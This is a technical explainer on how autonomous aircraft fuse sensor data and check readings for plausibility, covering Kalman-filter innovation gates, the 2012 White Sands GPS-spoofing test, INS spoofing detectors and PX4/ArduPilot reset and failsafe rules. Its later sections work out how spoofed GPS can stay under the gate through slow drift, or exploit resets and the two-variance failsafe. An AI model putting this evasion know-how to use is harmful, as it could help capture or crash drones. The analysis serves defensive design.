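# Sensor-fusion plausibility checks against spoofed and adversarial inputs in autonomous aircraft

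## How an autonomous aircraft checks one sensor against another

In an autonomous aircraft, software rather than a pilot controls the flight from moment to moment. The software relies on an estimate of the aircraft's position, velocity and attitude (its tilt and the direction it points), computed from on-board sensor readings. If the software uses a false reading, the aircraft can leave its route or fly into the ground even though every other part works as designed.

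A plausibility check rejects or flags a reading that conflicts with another sensor or with physical limits. Mykytyn, Brzozowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Sensor- and Communication-Based Issues of Autonomous UAVs*, describe it as comparing the reading with predicted or probable values to see whether it falls within an acceptable range. The check needs little computing power, which matters on a small drone, but it can miss sophisticated patterns of error.

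### What the sensors measure and how they err

Each kind of sensing is a modality, and each has its own way of going wrong.

An inertial measurement unit (IMU) uses accelerometers and gyroscopes to measure the aircraft's acceleration and rotation, and it needs no outside signal. Software calculates speed by adding up acceleration over many small time steps, then calculates distance from speed in the same way, so errors accumulate too. A constant error of 0.05 m/s² in one accelerometer makes the calculated position wrong by 2.5 m after ten seconds and by 90 m after a minute. According to ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, a guide to an open-source autopilot, a calculation from the IMU alone is usable for only a few seconds before its errors grow too large.

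Satellite navigation (GNSS, of which the American GPS is one system) measures position and velocity with errors that do not accumulate. The documentation of PX4, another open-source autopilot, lists typical standard deviations of 0.8 m for horizontal position, 1.5 m for vertical position and 0.2 m/s for horizontal speed. But GNSS readings can also briefly jump by a large amount, and some of these jumps would crash the aircraft if the software used them, according to ArduPilot's documentation. Most small drones rely on GPS alone to follow a route, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026).

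A barometer gives height from air pressure. In one flight log that ArduPilot publishes, its noise is only about 0.15 m, though errors of around 2 m are common during sudden manoeuvres, partly because the airflow over the sensor changes. It also drifts as the weather and the sensor's temperature change. A range finder, usually a laser or an ultrasonic device, measures the distance to whatever lies below. That distance changes over a slope or a row of trees even when the aircraft's height above sea level does not, and a payload hanging in the beam can block the sensor's view of the ground.

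A magnetometer senses the Earth's magnetic field to determine heading. Electric currents on board disturb it. An ArduPilot log from a ground vehicle shows the magnetometer error jumping past the permitted limit each time the throttle increases. An airspeed sensor measures speed through the air, which differs from ground speed because of the wind.

An aircraft can use cameras to measure its speed and to identify what is around it. An optical-flow sensor measures how fast the ground moves across the image, and software can combine this with the distance from a range finder to calculate speed. A camera can supply images to a perception model, a trained program that labels what is in them. LiDAR measures distances and shapes by scanning the surroundings with a laser.

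Several of these sensors overlap:

| Quantity | Common sensor | What else constrains it | Limits of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Barometer | GNSS altitude; range finder | The range finder helps only over fairly level ground |
| Horizontal velocity | GNSS | Optical flow with a range finder; airspeed with a wind estimate | Optical flow needs a valid range reading |
| Heading | Magnetometer | Two GNSS antennas; GNSS velocity set against the accelerometers | The last works only while the aircraft accelerates |
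| Horizontal position | GNSS | IMU readings added up from the last good position; camera-based tracking of movement | The error of both grows with time |
| What an object is | Camera with a perception model | On most drones, nothing | LiDAR can confirm that something is there, but not its meaning |

A pair of sensors is most useful when the two err in different ways. A barometer's altitude reading drifts over an hour as the weather changes, while GNSS altitude is noisier from second to second but does not drift with the weather. Autopilots let the user set how much weight each sensor gets. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter (EKF)* describes one setting that weighs the accelerometers against the barometer for height, and another that weighs GPS against the compass for heading.

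### Predict, compare, correct

The state estimator is the software that merges these readings into one estimate. PX4 and ArduPilot both use an extended Kalman filter (EKF) for this. The "state" it estimates includes position, velocity and attitude, as well as quantities that change slowly, such as the wind and each gyroscope's bias (the offset in its readings).

The filter repeats a cycle. It first predicts. It adds up the gyroscope readings to update the attitude, uses the attitude to convert the measured acceleration into north, east and down components, corrects for gravity, and adds up the result once for velocity and again for position. Each step also adds some error, so the filter enlarges its record of its own uncertainty, a matrix P called the covariance. Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV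 Framework*, give the equations for ArduPilot's current filter. With the noise term left out of the first line, they are:

x⁻ = f(x, u)

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

Here x is the previous state, u is the IMU data, and x⁻ is the predicted state. F describes how errors in the previous state carry over into the predicted state, and Q is the uncertainty that the prediction step adds.

Then a reading z arrives, say from the GNSS receiver. The filter calculates the reading that the sensor should have produced if the prediction were right, written h(x⁻), and subtracts it. The difference is the innovation:

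y = z − h(x⁻)

For a GNSS position, h simply picks the position out of the state. For an airspeed sensor it has to combine the predicted velocity with the estimated wind. Some disagreement is normal, since both the prediction and the sensor are imperfect. The variance of the innovation, S, expresses how much to expect:

S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R

R is the variance of the sensor's noise, and H (a linear approximation of h) converts the state's uncertainty into the sensor's units.

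Last comes the correction. The filter moves the state by some fraction of the innovation:

x = x⁻ + K y, with K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹

For a single quantity, if the prediction has a variance of 0.36 m² and the sensor 0.64 m², then K = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.64) = 0.36, and an innovation of 1 m moves the position estimate by 36 cm. If the prediction were more uncertain, the estimate would move further towards the sensor's measurement.

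K also applies the correction to quantities that the sensor did not measure. An error in attitude soon causes an error in position, so the filter can use a GNSS position to correct attitude, velocity and the gyroscopes' constant errors. This is a security weakness, because a false position that enters the filter also corrupts these other estimates.

### The innovation test

Between comparing and correcting, the filter tests whether the innovation is believable. The gate, g, is the largest innovation it accepts, counted in standard deviations. The test ratio is the squared innovation divided by the squared limit:

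test ratio = y² / (g² S)

When the ratio is above 1, the filter rejects the reading and skips the correction. PX4's *VteAidSource1d (UORB message)* defines the ratio this way for a separate PX4 filter that tracks a visual target. In ordinary flight with good sensors, the ratio is typically below 0.3, according to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*.

If the innovation has a standard deviation of 0.8 m, S is 0.64 m², and a gate of 5 sets the limit at 5 × 0.8 = 4 m. If the GNSS position suddenly jumps 6 m away from the prediction, the test ratio is 36 / (25 × 0.64) = 2.25 and the filter rejects the reading. If it jumps 2 m, the ratio is 4 / 16 = 0.25 and the filter accepts the reading, even if spoofing caused the jump.

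The example uses PX4's typical GNSS figure and assumes the prediction is almost exact. The prediction is usually less exact, which widens the limit. Suppose the aircraft has flown for a while without GNSS and the predicted position has a standard deviation of 3 m. S becomes 9 + 0.64 = 9.64 m², the limit rises to about 15.5 m, and the same 6 m jump scores 0.15. The check is therefore much weaker against an attacker who jams the receiver before transmitting a false position.

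PX4 uses the IMU only to make predictions, not as a reading to compare with them, so the IMU has no innovation of its own. If the IMU fails, the predictions go wrong and healthy sensors appear to disagree with them. ArduPilot notes that bad IMU data can produce large innovations for every measurement. A rejection therefore shows that a reading and a prediction conflict, but not which of them is wrong. One large innovation suggests a problem with that sensor, while many at once suggest a problem with the IMU. Investigators can look for this pattern afterwards because PX4 stores the innovation, its variance, the test ratio and a rejection flag for each reading, in the format given in PX4's *EstimatorAidSource1d (UORB message)*.

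### Voting and physical limits

Another kind of check compares sensors of the same type. If an aircraft carries three gyroscopes, and two measure a turn of 10 degrees a second while the third measures 40, software can take the median and ignore the third. With only two gyroscopes, it can detect a disagreement but has no majority to show which reading is wrong.

PX4 can run a separate filter for each combination of IMU and magnetometer, so two of each make four filters. A selector compares how well each filter agrees with its own sensors and selects the most consistent one. With three or more IMUs, it can use the median to isolate a bad gyroscope faster. When a drone has two GNSS receivers, however, PX4 uses one at a time, without voting between them, and switches to the other if the first stops sending data or its fix degrades.

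Voting works well when one component fails on its own, but it does little against an influence that reaches all the sensors being compared. Mykytyn and colleagues point out that if somebody spoofs every sensor of one type, the readings will match, so comparing them will not reveal the attack. Engineers call this a common cause, meaning one influence that corrupts several supposedly independent sensors in the same way. Icing on all of an aircraft's airspeed probes would be a common cause without any attacker.

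An aircraft can check a reading against physical limits without a second sensor of the same kind, and sometimes without any second sensor. For example, a drone with a top speed of 20 m/s cannot have moved 300 m between two readings one second apart. ArduPilot's early filter rejected a GPS position if the horizontal acceleration it implied differed too much from the predicted acceleration. It also set a maximum optical-flow rate, which caught data garbled in transfer. The developers have since removed this filter, but it formed the basis of the later ones.

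Before take-off, PX4 applies a limit of this sort to the GNSS position, which should not drift by more than 0.1 m/s while the aircraft is parked. In flight, it compares the rate of change of the range finder's reading with the filter's vertical velocity. If the measured distance to the ground shrinks at 2 m/s while the filter's vertical velocity is zero, something other than the ground is probably in the beam. PX4 runs this test only while the aircraft is not moving horizontally, because flying over a hill would produce the same mismatch.

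Checks based on physical limits can miss false data because they have to allow everything the aircraft can really do. For example, a false position that moves away at 10 m/s passes the speed test of a drone that can fly at 20 m/s.

### Faults, spoofing and adversarial inputs

A false sensor reading can come from a fault or from spoofing. A fault is an unintended error, such as a loose cable, a worn sensor or a bug in its software. Spoofing means feeding a sensor a counterfeit signal that it processes as real. Civil GPS is easy to spoof because its signals arrive weak and are neither encrypted nor authenticated. A nearby transmitter can overpower them, and the receiver then computes whatever position the transmitter's operator has chosen. Jamming only drowns the real signal in noise, which leaves the aircraft with no reading rather than a false one.

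An innovation test cannot distinguish a sensor fault from a spoofed signal, because either one produces a measurement that may or may not fit the prediction. Accidents that involved no attacker are therefore evidence about attacks. The comparison is limited because an attacker, unlike a broken sensor, can adjust the error to stay below the gate.

An adversarial input is a pattern or object designed to make a perception model give a wrong output, such as a printed design that the model labels as a clear landing spot. The camera works properly and records the scene accurately, but the error arises when the model interprets the image. The pixels themselves are plausible, and a second camera beside the first would probably record the same pattern and pass it to the same model. Sharifi and colleagues classify attacks on perception separately from attacks on navigation.

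A standalone sensor attack targets one sensor whose measured quantity no other sensor on board measures independently. Whether an attack is standalone depends as much on the aircraft as on the attack method. For example, falsifying a barometer reading is not a standalone attack on a drone that also has GNSS altitude and a range finder, but it is if the barometer is the only altitude sensor, except during the few seconds when the IMU can check the reading.

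### What a check requires

All of these methods can expose a false reading only if something independent constrains the same quantity. The constraint may come from a second type of sensor, the last trustworthy state carried forward by the IMU, a physical limit, or a model of how the aircraft should respond to its motor commands. Without such a constraint, further statistical analysis of the same reading will not help.

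At start-up, the filter has no past position to predict from. If the GNSS receiver is already delivering false positions, PX4 cannot detect this automatically because "no baseline comparison exists", so the operator has to notice that the position on the map is wrong and correct it by hand.

Independent sensors can have processed outputs that depend on each other, so independence is hard to judge from a list of parts. A barometer and a GNSS receiver rely on different physics, and an attacker would need quite different equipment to deceive each of them. But PX4 uses GNSS height, where available, to correct the barometer's slow drift, because GNSS height does not drift. A false GNSS altitude that passes the gate for long enough could therefore shift the barometer's correction too, and the two would still agree.

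Designers can also add a new constraint for the aircraft to check. In an example from a survey by Mykytyn and colleagues, two drones compare the distance between their GPS positions with the distance they measure directly by ultra-wideband radio. If a single transmitter spoofed both GPS receivers, both would tend to compute the same false position, so the GPS distance would fall towards zero. The radio distance would stay the same because the attacker does not control what the radio measures, and the mismatch would reveal the spoofing. The survey also describes a detector that compares a drone's GPS path with the path from a camera that tracks its movement over the ground.

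### False alarms and missed attacks

Even where an independent constraint exists, someone has to choose the gate size. According to ArduPilot's documentation for several sensors, a smaller gate makes the filter more likely to reject good measurements, while a larger one makes it more likely to accept bad ones.

A small gate rejects some good readings, and the rate is easy to calculate if the errors follow a normal distribution. About one good reading in 370 lies more than three standard deviations out, so at five readings a second, a gate of 3 would reject a good reading about every 74 seconds. A gate of 5 would reject about one in 1.7 million, or one in four days of continuous flight. Large errors are more common in practice than a normal distribution implies, particularly near buildings that reflect the satellite signals, so a designer has reason to make the gate larger still. In the example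 with a standard deviation of 0.8 m, increasing the gate from 3 to 5 raises the limit from 2.4 m to 4 m.

No comparable calculation exists for missed attacks, because an attacker chooses the size of the error, while noise is random. An attacker who knows the gate can stay inside it, and can try to shift the position gradually so that no single innovation is large.

Rejecting a reading also carries risk. A drone that discards its GNSS position must navigate with its remaining sensors, and many small drones have an IMU and little else to correct its drift. Layh and Gebre-Egziabher (2015), in *Robustness to Faults for a UAV*, cut off the GPS updates for three minutes in data from a test flight and found extreme drift in the purely inertial position. A second estimate, which used airspeed and heading, drifted far more slowly. A prolonged false alarm can therefore do as much harm as a modest spoofing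 attack, and a strict plausibility check is riskiest for a drone with no second source of position.

A larger threshold also lets an error grow for longer before the filter reacts. Until then, the error enters the velocity and attitude estimates, where it remains even after the filter drops the faulty sensor. Layh and Gebre-Egziabher address this by running several filters in parallel on different groups of sensors and blending their outputs. When one filter detects a fault, it outputs a larger uncertainty, its weight in the blend falls towards zero, and the software can later restart it from the other filters.

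A GPS fault on a small drone provided an unplanned test of the parallel design. On one flight, the receiver began to give wildly oscillating positions 44 seconds into the recording and did not recover until 132 seconds, a period that covered the taxi, take-off and first climb. No attacker was involved, and the cause was possibly a loose cable or outdated firmware. On the recorded data, the parallel design ignored the bad readings and kept a smooth track. During the flight itself, the aircraft was running a conventional filter without fault detection. That filter's estimate diverged and never recovered, even after the receiver did, and the drone stayed in the air because a person was flying it by hand.

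## White Sands, 2012: a fused navigation system follows false GPS

On 19 June 2012, a team from the University of Texas at Austin transmitted false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone hovering over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The drone carried a GPS receiver, an altimeter, a magnetometer and an IMU, and an EKF merged the data from all four. The drone still followed the false signals and descended until a safety pilot took over.

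The team had become interested in drones in December 2011, when Iran displayed a captured US surveillance drone almost intact. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's communication links and then fed it false GPS positions to make it land. The claim remains unverified. According to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), a university account, the team's leader found it implausible because the drone probably had access to encrypted military GPS.

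### The test

The US Department of Homeland Security agreed to the White Sands test on condition that the team supply all the equipment, including the drone to be attacked. The team chose a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter made by Adaptive Flight and used by police forces. It is about five feet (1.5 m) long and weighs about 10 pounds (4.5 kg). *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the drone's EKF as "loosely" coupled to GPS, meaning that it used the position and velocity calculated by the receiver rather than the measurements from each satellite.

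The ground controller commanded a hover at about 60 feet (18 m), or 50 feet in WNCG's account, and the autopilot held the drone there using the EKF's estimate. The transmitter stood on a hilltop about 620 m away. Before taking over the receiver, the team aligned the counterfeit signals with the real ones to within metres at the drone's antenna, so the receiver's reported position made no large jump that a check against physical limits could have caught.

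The team then introduced a false velocity and changed the false position to match. As the EKF's estimate moved away from the commanded hover point, the autopilot flew the aircraft in the opposite direction to compensate. The team used a false climb to force the drone down in the last three demonstrations, and WNCG reports that the safety pilot took manual control just before it would have hit the ground.

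Shepard and colleagues claim short-term control of the drone in three dimensions, based on this test and an earlier trial on campus. The conditions favoured the attackers, who owned the drone and knew where it was hovering. According to DefenceTalk, the team planned to try the attack on a moving drone from 10 km away the following year.

### Why the altimeter did not protect the height

The Hornet's filter ignored GPS altitude and used the altimeter as its only direct measurement of height, so a false GPS altitude alone would have had no effect on the height estimate. The altimeter was accurate enough for flights of about 20 minutes.

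However, the filter used GPS vertical velocity and a model of the aircraft's motion to predict the next height, and only then corrected that height with the altimeter. A false velocity therefore entered the estimate at every cycle, and the altimeter could remove only part of the error.

Suppose, for illustration, that the false velocity is 2 m/s upward, the filter runs ten times a second, and each altimeter reading removes 5% of the gap between predicted and measured height (K = 0.05). Each prediction raises the estimate by 0.2 m. The corrections grow with the gap until they cancel this rise, at a gap of 0.2 / 0.05 = 4 m. The estimate then stays about 4 m too high for as long as the false velocity lasts, so an autopilot that holds the estimate at 18 m flies at about 14 m. A larger false velocity or a smaller K would bring the aircraft lower.

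An innovation gate on the altimeter could have made this worse. The gate tests each reading against a prediction that contains the false data, so it can reject a correct reading. If the innovation has a standard deviation of 1 m and the gate is 5 standard deviations, a gap of 4 m has a test ratio of 16 / 25 = 0.64, and the filter accepts the reading. With a false velocity of 3 m/s, the gap grows towards 6 m. Once it passes 5 m, the ratio exceeds 1 and the filter rejects the altimeter, the only correct source of height on board. The estimate would then climb uncorrected at 3 m/s until the filter's growing uncertainty widened the limit enough for it to accept the altimeter again.

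A filter that merges two conflicting readings calculates a weighted compromise, assuming that both contain only random error, whereas a plausibility check tests whether both can be true at once. The Hornet carried the sensors for such a check. Its GPS receiver reported a climb while the aircraft was descending, and software could have compared the GPS vertical velocity with the altimeter's rate of change, much as PX4 does with its range finder. Shepard and colleagues describe no such comparison on the Hornet. The accelerometers could also have helped to show which sensor was wrong, because a real climb from a hover has to begin with an upward acceleration.

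### The disputed configuration

Accounts conflict over how the team had set up the aircraft, which affects how far the result applies to drones in service. Shepard and colleagues write that they flew the Hornet in its "stock" configuration, with no special alterations. Adaptive Flight, the Hornet's maker, instead describes an "unprotected UAV in ideal conditions" in a statement in sUAS News' *Adaptive Flight works with University of Texas for GPS spoofing tests*. The company says that all its products came with a mode for navigating without GPS, but that this mode was off at White Sands because the test needed a drone that relied on GPS.

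Both accounts could be accurate if the mode was an ordinary setting that an operator could switch off without modifying the aircraft. Each side also had a reason to prefer its own wording, because the researchers wanted to apply their result to other civil drones and the maker was announcing its GPS-denied software in the same statement.

It is unclear whether the mode would have stopped the attack. If the operator had selected it beforehand, false GPS should not have been able to steer the drone. But if the drone was meant to switch modes during flight, something had to trigger the change, and Adaptive Flight's statement describes no way of detecting a false signal. A trigger that waits for GPS to disappear would not work, because a spoofed receiver keeps delivering positions.

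Shepard and colleagues treat detection and fallback as separate requirements and recommend combining them. They wanted regulators to require spoof-resistant navigation on non-recreational civil drones above 18 pounds, a limit that would have exempted the Hornet. In simulations by Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026), some spoofing patterns crashed the drone, and a heading source independent of GNSS helped prevent these crashes.

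### Overt and covert capture

Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, count a drone as captured when the attacker can eventually dictate the position and velocity its software estimates. They call the capture covert if the attacker tries to evade detection and overt otherwise.

An overt attacker doesn't try to pass the innovation test and succeeds if the aircraft has no such test or nothing else to navigate by, while a covert attacker must keep the false measurements within the test's threshold. The White Sands attack had elements of both. The takeover was hard to detect from the receiver's output, but the aircraft then physically descended, which an altimeter could measure.

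Capture alone does not give the attacker precise control, which requires much more than making a drone crash. In a normal hover, if a gust pushes the drone 2 m east, the GPS position changes by 2 m and the autopilot flies back. Under spoofing, the GPS position is whatever the attacker transmits, so the autopilot no longer receives that feedback. Shepard and colleagues conclude that the attacker has to take over this part of the control loop, which requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres, in real time. The attacker also has to model how the autopilot responds and estimate the path it is trying to fly.

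### A test that adds up small disagreements

*Kalman Filter-based INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Aircraft* (Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues, 2016) proposes a detector that exploits the attacker's need to know the aircraft's true position. The detector uses an inertial navigation system (INS), which is an IMU plus the software that calculates position from its readings.

When a gust lifts an aircraft, or the autopilot reacts to a false position, the IMU measures the movement at once. If the false GNSS signal does not include the same movement, the two measurements disagree. An attacker who tracks the aircraft from the ground, for example with a laser, can add the movement to the signal. But the tracking instrument's errors also enter the signal, where they appear as movements the aircraft never made.

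Each disagreement may be far too small to fail an ordinary gate, so the detector adds them up. For a single quantity, the running total after k readings is:

q = y₁²/S₁ + y₂²/S₂ + … + yₖ²/Sₖ

Here y is the innovation and S is its variance, as in the ordinary test. The detector raises an alarm when q exceeds a threshold. The designer sets this threshold from an acceptable false-alarm rate and the chi-square distribution, which q follows when only normal noise is present.

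At two readings a second, 100 seconds of flight give 200 readings. With normal noise, q averages 200 with a standard deviation of 20. If spoofing shifts every innovation by one standard deviation, the test ratio of a single reading averages only 0.08 with a gate of 5, so the ordinary test would almost never reject one. But q averages 400, ten standard deviations above normal.

To measure how well this works, Tanıl and colleagues calculate the "integrity risk", the probability that the altitude estimate is wrong by more than 10 m and the detector has raised no alarm:

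integrity risk = P(altitude error > 10 m) × P(q < threshold)

They can multiply the two probabilities because they prove that the current altitude error is statistically independent of the innovations. They also assume an attacker who knows the exact error models of the aircraft's sensors and tracks the aircraft without delay. For this attacker, they derive the worst-case sequence of false measurements, which causes the most altitude error for the least increase in q.

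They then simulated a Boeing 747 on its final approach. If the attacker tracked the aircraft perfectly, an attack shorter than 135 seconds had an integrity risk below 10⁻⁷. At 140 seconds the risk was 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, and in longer attacks it rose towards 1, because the attacker could introduce the GPS error more slowly. When the standard deviation of the tracking error exceeded 4 mm, the risk stayed below 10⁻⁹, a typical aviation requirement, for every attack length they simulated. They consider tracking accurate to 4 mm unrealistic with any existing laser, radar or camera system, and conclude that the detector is highly effective.

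### Whether the result applies to a small drone

The 4 mm figure depends on very precise satellite measurements. The simulated 747 used the phase of the satellites' carrier waves, with a thermal noise of 2 mm, and compared it with measurements from a reference station on the ground. PX4's typical horizontal position error is 0.8 m. With that much noise, random tracking errors of 5 cm would raise q by less than 1 over 200 readings, compared with its normal spread of 20. If a drone has an ordinary receiver, an attacker could therefore track it far less accurately and still go undetected.

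The inertial sensors are also far more accurate than a small drone's. The simulated accelerometers have a bias error of 10⁻⁵ g, or about 0.0001 m/s². Left uncorrected for 135 seconds, that error would shift the calculated position by about 0.9 m. An error of 0.05 m/s² would shift it by about 456 m, so the filter would have to rely much more on GNSS to correct the IMU.

Tanıl and colleagues cap the length of the attack because they expect the transmitter to have a limited range. This is reasonable for an airliner, which covers 8.5 km in 135 seconds at the simulated speed of 63 m/s, but a hovering drone can stay within range for its whole flight.

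Their model of the tracking error also favours the detector because it treats the error as white noise, which changes at random from one reading to the next. A tracker can also have a steady error, for instance from a badly surveyed location, which adds no jitter that would conflict with the IMU's readings. An attacker might also try to smooth out the random part. In a later version of the work, *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position*, Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues (2017) answer that smoothing would delay the false signal relative to the aircraft's real movement, which could itself reveal the attack. They expect the delay to matter more for fast movements than for slow ones, so this defence may work better on a small, agile drone than on a 747.

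The running total also requires an accurate noise model. If the designer sets the variance 10% too low, q rises by about 20 over 200 readings, or one standard deviation, without any attack. Setting the variance too high hides part of a real attack's effect. The later version also does not establish how repeatedly testing the same growing total affects the rates of false alarms and missed attacks. Both papers rely on simulation and statistical analysis rather than flights under attack.

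Inside GNSS (2018) raises a more basic objection, that the IMU is not fully independent of GNSS. Navigation filters regularly use GNSS to calibrate the accelerometers, so a small false GNSS error can produce a wrong calibration that an attacker then exploits slowly. The inertial position drifts, and the spoofed GNSS position can drift with it. The article calls such methods "transient detectors" because they work only until the false data has contaminated the inertial position.

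The simulated 747 has the same weakness, since the integrity risk rises towards 1 when a perfect tracker has enough time. *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, a 2024 paper, claims that an attack on GPS alone can evade any detector if the drone's control system meets a certain stability condition. As a remedy, Inside GNSS proposes mixing GNSS data less deeply into the inertial results that the detector uses for comparison.

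## The innovation checks in PX4 and ArduPilot

PX4 and ArduPilot both use the innovation test to accept or reject each GNSS reading, and both let the user set the gate. After rejecting readings for several seconds, the filter may discard its prediction and restart from the GNSS position, so a false position that fails the test can still enter the estimate later. A false position can also pass every test if it drifts slowly enough.

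### From the receiver to the gate

PX4 first checks the quality of the GNSS data. For ten seconds by default, the receiver must track at least six satellites and report a horizontal error below 3 m, a vertical error below 5 m and a speed error below 0.5 m/s. The receiver computes these error figures from whatever signals it is tracking, so a strong and complete set of counterfeit signals can also pass these checks.

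Some receivers also issue a warning when they suspect spoofing. PX4's table of GNSS requirements does not include such a warning, and neither do the failsafe conditions in ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*. Either autopilot may still act on the warning elsewhere.

Readings that pass the quality checks go to the innovation test. ArduPilot has one gate for GPS position and another for GPS velocity, and PX4 has a gate for each type of observation. *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature* (Kim, Narendran and colleagues, 2024) gives PX4's default threshold as 5 standard deviations.

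Users sometimes widen a gate for reasons unrelated to security. Vibration can corrupt the IMU data so badly that the height estimate diverges from the readings of healthy sensors. If better mounting does not fix this, the PX4 documentation suggests doubling the gate of the main height sensor and raising the accelerometer noise that the filter assumes. Doubling a gate divides its test ratios by four, and the documentation warns that the changes make the filter more sensitive to errors in GPS vertical velocity, the quantity that the White Sands team falsified. Poor autopilot mounting can therefore weaken a drone's check against spoofing.

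### Rejection and reset

Skipping rejected readings works well for a brief glitch. If the rejections continue, the filter's own estimate may be wrong, perhaps because of a bad compass. A filter that kept rejecting good GNSS data would never recover from its own error, so both autopilots let the filter reset its estimate to the GNSS values.

ArduPilot resets position and velocity when GPS readings have disagreed with the filter's prediction for long enough, usually about seven seconds. The EK3_GLITCH_RAD setting controls how far the position uncertainty may grow before the reset. A larger value lets the filter ignore larger glitches, but it also lets IMU and compass errors build up for longer. If the setting is zero, the filter clips innovations that exceed the gate to the gate limit instead of rejecting the readings. According to ArduPilot, this can help when poor sensor data causes a loss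 of navigation, but it makes the filter more susceptible to GPS glitches.

PX4 has two modes. Automatic mode, the default, assumes that GNSS is generally reliable and will probably recover, while dead-reckoning mode assumes that GNSS may be lost permanently.

| Situation | Automatic mode | Dead-reckoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| The filter keeps rejecting GNSS position, but airspeed or optical flow still works | Resets to the GNSS position | Does not reset |
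| The filter keeps rejecting GNSS position and has no other source of position or velocity | Resets to the GNSS position | May reset |
| GNSS altitude drifts while GNSS is the height reference | Resets height to GNSS | Marks GNSS as faulty |
| The operator enables GNSS in flight while it is giving a false position | Resets to the false position | Rejects GNSS if the difference is large |

Dead-reckoning mode also stops using both GNSS position and GNSS altitude when either one fails its check, and resumes using them only when the check that failed passes again. This helps against spoofing because one counterfeit signal usually produces both values. But the mode protects only aircraft that have another source of navigation data. On a small drone with no airspeed sensor, optical flow or camera-based positioning, the filter may still reset to the false position.

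PX4's standard outdoor configuration uses GNSS as the height reference. If the user selects the barometer instead, PX4 blocks height resets to GNSS unless the barometer data fails completely.

Two other rules can weaken a rejection. If a drone has two receivers and PX4 switches between them, the filter resets its horizontal position to the one reported by the new receiver, apparently without applying the gate first. ArduPilot's software for fixed-wing aircraft switches to an older filter, DCM, if the EKF stops using GPS while the receiver still reports a three-dimensional fix. According to ArduPilot, this is a fallback for when the EKF does not treat the GPS as accurate. A spoofed receiver normally reports such a fix, so correctly rejecting its data could trigger the fallback.

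### When ArduPilot's failsafe starts

ArduPilot's multicopter software monitors what it calls "variances" for position, velocity and compass, which measure how far each sensor disagrees with the filter on a scale from 0 (good) to 1 (bad). If any two exceed a threshold for one second while the aircraft is armed, the failsafe starts. By default, an aircraft in an autonomous mode that needs GPS then switches to landing, and a pilot can still control its tilt. The user can instead set the failsafe to make the aircraft hover at constant altitude or only to report the problem. In manual modes that do not need GPS, the aircraft normally flies on, but the pilot cannot switch to an autonomous mode until the problem clears.

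ArduPilot gives a practical range of 0.6 to 1.0 for the threshold. A low value can force a landing during aggressive manoeuvres, while a high one lets the aircraft fly further off course before landing. ArduPilot publishes a flight log in which the GPS reported inaccurate positions and velocities. It attributes the errors to radio interference, probably from a high-powered transmitter nearby, and not to an attack. The position and velocity figures both rose above 0.8, and the aircraft began to land soon afterwards.

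The requirement for two figures prevents a single bad sensor from ending a flight, but it may also let some attacks go undetected. If an attacker makes the position jump by 50 m but leaves the velocity correct, the position figure exceeds the threshold, but the velocity and compass figures may not, so the failsafe may never start. After about seven seconds the filter resets to the false position, the disagreement disappears, and the drone keeps flying with the wrong position estimate. If the attacker also falsifies velocity badly, the failsafe should start well before the reset and land the drone, although a forced landing may be all the attacker wanted.

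### A drift that stays inside the gate

An attacker can avoid both rejection and failsafe by moving the false position slowly. Suppose GNSS readings arrive five times a second, the correction gain K is 0.1, and the false position drifts at 0.5 m/s. It moves 0.1 m between readings. The first innovation is 0.1 m, and the filter corrects a tenth of it, which leaves 0.09 m. The next reading adds another 0.1 m, so the second innovation is 0.19 m. The innovation grows until each correction equals the movement between readings:

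steady innovation = drift speed × time between readings / K = 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 1 m

With a standard deviation of 0.8 m and a gate of 5, the limit is 4 m, and the test ratio is 1² / 4² = 0.06. This ratio is well inside the range for ordinary flight with good sensors. The filter accepts every reading, and the estimate moves 300 m in ten minutes. An autopilot holding a hover would fly the aircraft 300 m in the opposite direction.

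The gate does limit the speed of the attack. In this example, the innovation reaches the 4 m limit at a drift of 2 m/s, so any slower drift can continue indefinitely. Ten minutes at just under 2 m/s produces a position error of almost 1,200 m. ArduPilot's clipping option caps each innovation at 4 m, so it would impose the same speed limit after a false jump of any size. With that option, ArduPilot recommends a smaller gate setting of 300, or three standard deviations, which would lower the speed limit to 1.2 m/s.

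The example ignores noise, keeps the filter's gain constant and corrects only position. A real filter also corrects its velocity estimate, so it would gradually treat a steady false drift as real motion, and the innovation would shrink below 1 m, making the attack harder to detect. An attack that falsifies only position is easier to detect, because the true GNSS velocity conflicts with the false movement. If the attacker also falsifies velocity, the change of 0.5 m/s has a test ratio of only 0.25 at first, given PX4's typical error of 0.2 m/s and a gate of 5. The example also assumes that the aircraft has no camera or optical-flow sensor to measure its movement over the ground.

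### The cumulative-sum test

A steady drift pushes every innovation in the same direction, so a detector can look for a small excess that persists. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a score:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r| − b)

Here S(k) is the score after reading k (not the innovation's variance, which also has the symbol S), |r| is the size of the innovation in standard deviations, and b is an allowance that the test subtracts at each reading. The test raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Unlike the running total that Tanıl and colleagues propose, the score falls back towards zero when the readings are normal.

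With b = 1 and an alarm threshold of 10, the score stays near zero under normal noise, because |r| averages 0.8 and the score tends to fall by 0.2 per reading. The drift of 0.5 m/s shifts each innovation by 1 m, or 1.25 standard deviations, and raises the average |r| to about 1.35. The score then rises by 0.35 per reading and passes 10 after 29 readings, or about 6 seconds. Because the innovation first takes a few seconds to build up, the alarm comes roughly 9 seconds after the attack begins, when the false position has moved 4 or 5 m.

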